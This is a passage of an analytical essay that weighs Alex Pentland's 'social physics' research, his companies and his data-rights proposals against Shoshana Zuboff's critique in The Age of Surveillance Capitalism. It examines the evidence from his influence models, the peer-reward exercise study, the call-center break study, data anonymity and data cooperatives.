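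Eagle and Pentland ultimately wanted to build a program that could "perceive aspects of a user's life more accurately than a human observer," including the user. They noted that others could put such predictions to "less savory uses."

### Idea flow and the mathematics of influence

Pentland's theory concerns interactions between people. A sales team improves, for example, when someone brings back a useful trick from another office and the team talks enough for everyone to pick it up. Pentland calls the search for new ideas "exploration" and the talk that coordinates a group "engagement". Together they produce "idea flow", the spread of ideas and behavior through a social network. "Social learning" is the process by which new ideas become habits, partly through social pressure.

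Some of his evidence comes from experiments on how well groups solve problems. In *A New Social Science* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015), a review of the book, Lee Rainie reports that cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not significantly predict a group's performance. Groups did best when their members took roughly equal turns in conversation, and the members' ability to read social signals was the second most important factor.

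To measure influence, Pentland and his colleagues used a model in which each person's state depends on everyone's state a moment earlier:

P(person i's state now) = Σⱼ Rᵢⱼ × P(person i's state now, given person j's state before)

The weight Rᵢⱼ stands for how strongly person j influences person i, and the weights of the influences on each person add up to 1. Suppose Ann is either at work or at home, and the weights are 0.5 for her own previous state, 0.3 for Bob's and 0.2 for Carol's. If these previous states, taken one at a time, imply chances of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 that Ann is now at work, the model's estimate is 0.45 + 0.24 + 0.06, or 75 percent. Eighty people with two states each have about a trillion trillion possible combinations of states, but the model needs only 6,400 weights and a few small tables for each person.

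In a study of 23 badge wearers, the estimated weights correlated at 0.92 with people's centrality in their social network. In the phone data, the weights matched working relationships at MIT. Pentland concluded that the weights measure real influence.

But the model defines influence as prediction. If Bob arrives at nine and Ann at ten because of the same weekly meeting, his arrival predicts hers even if they have never spoken. Friends with similar tastes may also behave alike without persuading each other. To tell whether Bob influences Ann, someone has to change his behavior and see what she does. Varian made the same point about Google's data.

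### Paying people for their friends' exercise

Pentland's group ran such experiments. For *The Social fMRI* (Aharony, Pan and colleagues, 2011), they gave phones to 130 adults in a community of young families beside a university. In autumn 2010, 108 of them joined a program to encourage physical activity, which the phones measured with motion sensors. The program paid up to $5 every three days, depending on how active people had been compared with their own previous week.

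The researchers divided the participants into three groups. Members of the first earned money for their own activity. Members of the second did too, but could also see the progress of two "buddies." Members of the third, the peer-reward group, saw their buddies' progress and earned money only for their buddies' activity. Someone in this group who went for a walk earned money for two other people and nothing for herself. In ordinary operant conditioning, by contrast, the reward goes to whoever performs the behavior. The researchers expected the people who profited to encourage the people who exercised.

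| Group | People who finished | Activity before | Activity in last 20 days | Increase per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid for own activity | 16 | 1.162 | 1.199 | 0.012 |
| Same, but also saw buddies' progress | 40 | 1.266 | 1.336 | 0.025 |
| Paid for buddies' activity | 41 | 1.216 | 1.342 | 0.042 |

Activity rose by about 10 percent in the peer-reward group and 3 percent in the group without buddies, although winter was approaching. Each dollar bought about three and a half times as much extra activity in the peer-reward group as in the group without buddies. Pentland's idea that incentives work better when they use social ties looks promising on these figures.

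However, the difference between the two groups with buddies was not significant overall, so the study does not show that paying people for their friends' activity works better than letting them see that activity. People with buddies were also already more active before the program began, which weakens the comparison with people who had none. Aharony and colleagues called their results "not fully conclusive."

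Their significance tests also appear to have compared days rather than people. Five of the six test statistics for activity in pairs of groups were multiples of 1/23 or 1/39, and the study covered 23 days before the program started and 39 days after. Readings from successive days come from the same people, so counting each day as separate evidence exaggerates how certain the result is. For example, one or two energetic people could raise the average of a group of 16 every day.

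An independent randomized experiment partly supports the idea. Babcock and Hartman (2010), in *Networks and Workouts*, found that students they paid to exercise increased their gym visits more if more of their friends were also in the paid group. Unpaid students were not influenced by their friends, so exercise did not simply spread from person to person.

### Coffee breaks at the call center

Pentland's most famous intervention took place at a Bank of America call center. According to Waber, four teams of about 20 employees wore badges for six weeks. The bank gave team members separate 15-minute breaks to keep the phones covered. Employees whose contacts also talked to one another finished calls faster, with a correlation of −0.61 between this kind of cohesion and average call time. The researchers then had two of the teams take their breaks together. Three months later, cohesion had risen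 by about half a standard deviation.

The thesis does not establish that productivity rose as well. Its abstract says the change in breaks brought a positive change in outcomes, but the chapter on the study says the bank had not yet released productivity data for the second phase. Managers forecast a gain of $15 million a year, but Waber could not validate that figure. The thesis also does not report separately on the two teams that kept the old schedule, so something else may have caused even the rise in cohesion.

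Later accounts make stronger claims. Rainie presents the $15 million as a result, and press coverage in 2014 put the productivity gain at 15 to 20 percent. The bank may have released more data after Waber finished his thesis, but these claims need support from those data and from a comparison with the unchanged teams.

The idea of a shared break is plausible and easy to try. Nature News' *Get a (social) life* covered an earlier study by Waber in which close-knit colleagues were more productive, but talking during a task lowered productivity. A shared break lets people talk without interrupting their work. Zaltz Austwick (2014) complained in *Social physics and antisocial science*, a review of Pentland's book, that it includes only success stories, almost all from Pentland's own work, and asked what had happened when things went wrong.

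### A nervous system for society

In his 2011 essay, Pentland argued that society's water, transport and health systems still follow designs from the 1800s and respond poorly to what people are doing. He proposed rebuilding them as control systems, which work somewhat like a thermostat. Sensors would observe behavior, models would predict demand and people's reactions, and the system would adjust.

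Public health officials were already beginning to use phone networks to look for the unusual patterns of movement that accompany outbreaks of diseases such as SARS. Pentland imagined a checkup that the system schedules just as you begin to get sick, and a city hall without lines. The essay's title also mentions better energy systems, but the essay gives no worked example. In Brookings' *Social physics for better life*, he pointed to a 2013 project in which 90 research organizations analyzed phone records from Côte d'Ivoire to improve health and transport.

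Pentland wanted these systems to be socially efficient, meaning that whatever benefits an individual also benefits society. He doubted that open markets would achieve this fairly, because corporations and governments have the computing power to outwit ordinary people. He also thought that planners needed better incentives to get people "to participate in the plan." His example was a 2009 contest to find ten red balloons placed around the United States. His team beat more than 4,000 others by rewarding people for recruiting searchers as well as for finding balloons. A single contest cannot show how well the method would work in a health system.

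The essay claims that grouping people by their behavior predicts their disease risk, finances and political views five to ten times as accurately as traditional demographics, citing the website of Sense Networks, a company Pentland helped found. Rainie doubted that the "laws" of social physics apply equally across ages, races and classes, and Zaltz Austwick thought Pentland dismissed class and markets to avoid political arguments. These doubts matter more for a national health system than for an MIT laboratory, where most people share an employer and a daily routine.

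Pentland declined to discuss the "final control actions" of his systems, because he thought they would depend on the details of each system. But these are the actions people would feel, such as a higher price or a closed road. He warned that the same tools could make George Orwell's all-controlling state a reality. As a remedy, he proposed a New Deal on Data, which would give people ownership-like rights over data about themselves.

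## Zuboff's charges against Pentland and the case for his side

Zuboff devotes most of chapter 15 of *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* to Pentland because he explains his theories, which technology executives seldom do. She draws five principles from his writing and compares them with passages from Skinner. Pentland does not appear to have answered her by name. The closest he has come is a podcast interview, *Shared Wisdom, with Dr. Alex Pentland* (2025), in which he said he likes data science about communities but dislikes "the surveillance capitalism stuff," where companies "get everything about you so they can sell you more stuff." The case for his side therefore comes mostly from work he published before her book and from reviews by others.

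### Completing Skinner

Zuboff writes that Pentland "completes" Skinner without ever mentioning him. Both men worked with animals early on; as an undergraduate, Pentland worked out how to estimate Canada's beaver population from space by counting ponds. She likens his incentives to Skinner's schedules of reinforcement, and she notes that a section of his book is titled "Social Physics Versus Free Will and Dignity," which sounds like an echo of Skinner's *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*. In *The Limits of Social Engineering* (2014), a review for MIT Technology Review, the writer Nicholas Carr had already called social physics a variation on the "behavioralism" of the 1960s.

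But the two theories explain learning differently. In operant conditioning, people learn from the consequences of their own actions. Pentland thinks they learn mostly by copying. In *Social Physics*, he cites mathematical models in which the best strategy is to spend 90 percent of one's effort finding and copying people who seem to be doing well, and 10 percent experimenting and thinking things through alone. In the 1960s, the psychologist Albert Bandura used imitation as evidence against Skinner when he showed that children copy adults they have merely watched, without any reward.

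Zuboff's comparison works better for Pentland's incentives. He says he focuses on "changing the connections between people" rather than on changing each person separately. In his group's exercise study, some participants earned money when their buddies were active. A behaviorist could describe this as two-step conditioning: the money reinforces the buddies' encouragement, and the encouragement reinforces the exercise. Skinner regarded other people's approval as a common reinforcer, so he could easily have explained the scheme.

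If Pentland completes any behaviorist program, it is closer to the methodological behaviorists' than to Skinner's. He grants that humans have a "capacity for independent thought" but says social physics need not account for it. Carr quotes him as admitting that this leaves "an irreducible kernel of uncertainty" in his models. Skinner criticized methodological behaviorists for doing the same, accepting that mental events exist and then leaving them out.

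### The view from above

Zuboff also objects to the position from which Pentland looks at people. He has compared observing a conversation across a room to "watching beavers from outer space" and to Jane Goodall watching gorillas. Goodall studied chimpanzees, and Zuboff repeats the mistake when she defends Goodall. Pentland writes that "we" can use the equations of social physics to tune cities, but he never defines "we." Zuboff asks whether he means data scientists like himself, and perhaps the owners of the machines.

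Zuboff leaves out context that favors Pentland when she quotes his 2011 essay *Society's Nervous System*. She quotes his hope for "a quantitative, predictive science of human organizations and human society," but omits the essay's warning that these tools could make Orwell's all-controlling state a reality. In his 2009 paper *Reality Mining of Mobile Communications*, the warning comes immediately after the same words. In 2009 Pentland also warned against companies that keep data secret and governments that use data while preventing the public from examining their conclusions. This partly answers the question about "we," since he wants the people being observed to be able to challenge the observers. But he doesn't explain who would choose the observers or remove them.

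Pentland's other defense is consent: he writes that participants in his studies know what happens to their data and can leave at any time. Zuboff suspects his group of wanting to monitor people without their awareness. She cites a 2014 paper in which he, Waber and others wrote that electronic sensors may convey "a slight sense of surveillance," which will probably fade as the devices shrink. She concludes that they thought continuous monitoring could succeed only if people were unaware of it, but they claim less than that in the passage she quotes. Researchers have an ordinary reason to want unobtrusive instruments, because people behave differently when they feel watched. Zuboff's worry is more serious in workplaces, where employees may find it hard to refuse when a manager asks them to wear a badge.

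### Plans, politics and class

Zuboff's next charge is that Pentland would replace politics with computation. She pairs a complaint about "the despotism of democracy" from Frazier, Skinner's fictional planner, with Pentland's claim that a predictive science of society could change how "government officials, industry managers, and citizens think and act." The two passages don't match well, because Frazier rejects democracy, whereas Pentland expects citizens to use the new science along with officials and managers.

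She has better evidence in his remark that the main barriers to progress in health, transport and energy are privacy concerns and the lack of consensus about "the trade-offs between personal and social values." Settling such trade-offs is a large part of what politics is for, but Pentland writes as if the disagreement were holding up progress.

His recent projects leave more room for politics. In the 2025 podcast interview he described a "living lab" as a community that tries a new policy on perhaps half the town and compares the results. He also recommended deliberation.io, a free platform for group discussion that he said schools and mayors are using. In SuperDataScience's *Why AI Keeps Failing Society* (2025), a podcast about his new book *Shared Wisdom*, he blames AI for the collapse of the Soviet Union. If he means the mathematical planning of the Soviet economy, he now warns against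 the kind of plan Zuboff accused him of wanting. But this came years after her book, so it cannot show what he thought in 2014.

Zuboff criticizes Pentland's claim that political and economic classes are "oversimplified stereotypes of a fluid and overlapping matrix of peer groups." Rainie, reviewing the book for Issues in Science and Technology, partly agreed with Pentland, because peer networks do shape much of modern life. Zuboff goes too far when she says that Pentland sorts people by behavior and not by income or race. In his 2009 paper, he defined a city's subgroups by demographics as well as behavior, although he thought behavior mattered more. He also compared the diversity of communication in British regions with an index of deprivation that included income and access to health care. In a study described by the Santa Fe Institute, he and his colleagues used 100 million credit card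 records and found that richer and poorer people had different shopping patterns.

Carr's objection is harder to answer. He granted that peers may largely determine behavior, but argued that history, money and prejudice determine who those peers are. A model that takes existing patterns of influence as given will encourage people "to optimize the status quo rather than challenge it." The mathematician Cathy O'Neil developed this point from Carr's review in a post on her blog mathbabe, *No, Sandy Pentland, let's not optimize the status quo*. She wrote that orchestras hired many more women when they began to hold auditions behind a sheet, because they had decided that only the sound should count. She contrasted this with an imaginary company whose female programmers often leave after six months and are never promoted. A program trained on its records would reject women's résumés, and nobody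 would ask why the women left. In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned a hiring tool that had learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's."

Badge data could cause the same trouble. If a team never invites one colleague to lunch, her badge will show that she is poorly connected. A manager might see a problem with the team or with her, and the equations of social physics don't determine which view is right. A more sympathetic review of *Social Physics*, in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, also asked whether Pentland was offering a science or an ideology, but called the book "a work of great value" for the breadth and ingenuity of its research.

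### Using friends to apply pressure

Frazier says that control "always rests in the last analysis in the hands of society." Zuboff compares this with Pentland's proposal to use exchanges between people "to generate social pressure for change." This is her best pair of quotations, because both men want the group to change its members. She objects that, as psychologists know, social pressure produces obedience and conformity.

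Pentland argues that such pressure can serve good ends cheaply. He reports that one social incentive reduced electricity consumption by 17 percent, more than four times the effect of a typical campaign. His group has also tried to account for the harm. MIT Media Lab's *Human Dynamics* compares a scheme based on peer pressure with a Pigouvian one, which taxes or pays people according to how their actions affect others. The peer scheme can need a smaller budget, even after the researchers count "the social cost of peer pressure." This comparison at least includes the harm from pressure, but in a model of this kind the researcher decides how large that harm is.

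Pentland doesn't always want more conformity, either. Zuboff cites his work with eToro, an online trading platform, as an example of keeping people within a plan. But in the passage she quotes, the incentives led isolated traders to engage more with others and "too interconnected" traders to engage less. Pentland was trying to break up an echo chamber in which traders became overconfident by copying one another. He says this raised the traders' profitability by 6 percent, doubling it, which makes sense only if he means that returns rose from about 6 percent to about 12 percent. He also calls contrarians important and recommends looking for people who can predict what others will do but act differently themselves, because they probably know something the others don't.

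In *Alex Pentland on Datafying the Social for Frictionless Cybernetic Governance*, the P2P Foundation reproduces a 2018 critique arguing that redesigning the "social fabric" is hard to reconcile with freedom because it influences people mainly without their awareness. That doesn't describe the exercise study well, since participants could see their buddies' progress, but open pressure can also be hard to resist. Someone who turns down $5 for exercising loses only her own money. If her buddies would earn the $5 instead, she disappoints them by refusing.

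### Whether the individual is a fiction

In his article "The Death of Individuality," Pentland urged readers to drop "the fiction of individuals as the unit of rationality." Zuboff sets this beside Skinner's "To man qua man we readily say good riddance" and his claim that "a person does not act upon the world, the world acts upon him."

Pentland used the same phrase in a very similar essay for Edge, where he criticized the economists' model of a person who knows what he wants and acts to get it. He argued that this model cannot easily explain bubbles and panics. After the 2008 crash, for example, many homeowners owed more than their houses were worth. Researchers found that once a few walked away from their mortgages, many neighbors did the same, although people had previously considered this almost criminal. (The example is not conclusive, since neighbors' houses lose value together and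 many people may have had the same reason to default.) Pentland concluded that people are "collectively rational" in most things and individually rational only in some areas.

Most of the essay describes how people come to want things and does not tell them to conform. It recommends that communities take in a constant stream of outside ideas, because their members then decide better than they could alone. This advice depends on people who look beyond their own group and bring those ideas in.

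Zuboff thinks Skinner would have found Pentland "entirely justified" in rejecting the individual. But Skinner wrote in *Science and Human Behavior* that it is always an individual who behaves, even in a group. He denied that an inner agent causes the behavior, which is a different claim from Pentland's.

Pentland spoke more loosely in a lecture at Google, where he said, "I don't think we are individuals." Zuboff also quotes his claim that people depart from their regular social patterns "only a few percent of the time." He told MIT News, more cautiously, that simple principles explain 80 or 90 percent of the variance "in some cases." Even if departures are rare, they may include the day someone quits her job or reports a crime that her colleagues have accepted. A planner who treats them as noise could miss the decisions that matter most to the person making them.

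### The companies

Zuboff's most direct evidence comes from Pentland's businesses. In 2010 he and several colleagues founded Sociometric Solutions to sell the badge. The company, which became Humanyze in 2015, produces about forty measures of how employees move, talk and connect. Sense Networks analyzed location data. The advertising company YP bought it in 2014 and promoted its ability to reach shoppers near a store, at home or at work. Endor, another company he cofounded, advertised an engine that could "explain and predict any sort of human behavior."

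Sense Networks' business looks very much like what Pentland said in 2025 that he disliked. His 2009 paper on data rights used the company's maps of people's movements in San Francisco and listed advertising among the uses of such knowledge. Endor's slogan, however, is a sales claim and doesn't show that the product worked. Pentland also exaggerated in *Scientific American*, where he wrote that shared coffee breaks at Bank of America had "resulted in" the $15 million gain, which he calls a forecast in his own book.

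In Pentland's defense, the same lab has produced things that few people would object to. In the 2025 interview where he criticized surveillance capitalism, Pentland said he is proudest of a simple nonprofit system that advises nurses who visit homes in poor countries. He said it serves 400 million people and helps with one in thirty births worldwide. Waber has said that employees choose whether to wear Humanyze's badge and that employers see only group results. These protections are real, but the company could remove them.

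### The New Deal on Data

Zuboff discusses Pentland's main safeguard, the New Deal on Data. In his 2009 paper, published by the World Economic Forum, he based it on three rights of ownership in English common law. People would have the right to possess data about themselves, to control its use, and to destroy it or pass it on. Companies would hold the data as a Swiss bank holds money, and would need consent for everything they did with it. He added that policy should encourage the pooling of anonymous data for the common good, such as detecting disease outbreaks. According to Rainie, he would enforce the rights through computer networks that track each person's permissions, backed by contracts with penalties. Pentland conceded in *Social Physics* that these changes would "do little to protect against the government itself."

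Zuboff objects that data ownership leaves the original collection of data unquestioned. She later compared it to negotiating how many hours a seven-year-old may work when the real issue is child labor. One of Pentland's arguments supports her, since he expected the New Deal to bring greater profits "as people become more comfortable sharing data." But she quotes him attacking the "current steal-all-your-data paradigm," which fits poorly with her suggestion that he accepts surveillance capitalism as a necessary condition of his ideal society. Both think companies take data wrongly, but only Pentland thinks a fair bargain would solve the problem.

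His research makes such a bargain harder to defend. He wrote in "How Big Data Can Transform Society for the Better" (*Scientific American*) that digital records "tell a more accurate story of our lives" than anything we choose to reveal. If so, a person who agrees to share her records cannot know how much they will reveal. And if her friends' behavior predicts hers, a company can keep learning about her from their data after she withdraws her own.

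Anonymity is also weaker than the New Deal requires. Pentland wrote for Brookings that several research groups had tried to re-identify people and failed. In 2015, however, he coauthored *Unique in the Shopping Mall*, a study in *Science* led by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye. The researchers examined three months of credit card records for 1.1 million people, without names or card numbers, and found that knowing the shop and day of four of a person's purchases was enough to single out 90 percent of the people. Hundreds of customers may visit the same bakery on Monday, but very few also buy shoes in a particular shop on Tuesday. Knowing the approximate prices raised the risk further, and making the data coarser helped little.

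Pentland's group had already proposed an alternative, the Open Personal Data Store, which Zaltz Austwick thought could be revolutionary. Users keep their own data and decide who has access. An outside program can send a question, such as whether someone is near a stadium, and receive only the answer. This exposes much less than a shared dataset, though somebody still has to decide which questions to allow.

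The New Deal's effect on law is uncertain. Stanford HAI's *Sandy Pentland* (2025) mentions discussions that Pentland co-led at the World Economic Forum, and his biographies say these led to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018. That law lets people obtain, move and often delete data about themselves, much as he proposed. But a 1995 directive had already given Europeans a right of access, and the regulation treats data protection as a fundamental right rather than treating data as property.

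### Data cooperatives and loyal agents

Pentland has since moved away from individual ownership. In Klein's *Q&A with Sandy Pentland* (2019), he and his coauthors propose data cooperatives modeled on credit unions, which would hold members' data and have a legal duty to act in their interest. The proposal appeared a month after Zuboff's book, but nothing suggests it was a response to her. In *The Data Economy We Need*, an interview with the Oliver Wyman Forum, he compared such cooperatives to the trade unions of the industrial era. Pentland, Lipton and Hardjono's *Building the New Economy* asks why data and AI are "in the hands of so few people." Zuboff's complaint that power does not enter Pentland's thinking is therefore out of date.

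A cooperative would still need some way to use that power. A union can strike because a factory needs its workers. Members of a data cooperative can withhold their data only if they can do without the service, or if the law requires the company to serve them anyway.

The philosopher Mathias Risse discusses Zuboff and Pentland together in *On Surveillance Capitalism, Instrumentarian Power, and Social Physics* (2023). He describes social physics as the potential to put big data to beneficial use, and finds common ground between Zuboff and *Dialectic of Enlightenment* by Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno. He argues that a good society needs strong democracy and a fair distribution of wealth as well as rights. On his view, people could have every right in the New Deal and still have too little say over how their society uses data or who benefits.

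In *Shared Wisdom*, Pentland wants AI to help people learn what others think, hold better conversations and understand themselves. He also promotes "loyal agents," AI assistants that individuals would own and that would serve their interests instead of being "another persuasion engine." Such an assistant would need a lot of information about its owner, particularly since Pentland says that people often don't know what they want until they try it. He points out that some open-source models now run on a smartphone without a data center, so the owner could keep that information private. But in the same 2025 interview where he criticized surveillance capitalism, he spoke warmly of ChatGPT's new ability to buy things for its users, with OpenAI taking a small share of each sale. OpenAI owns that assistant and has its own interest in what people buy.
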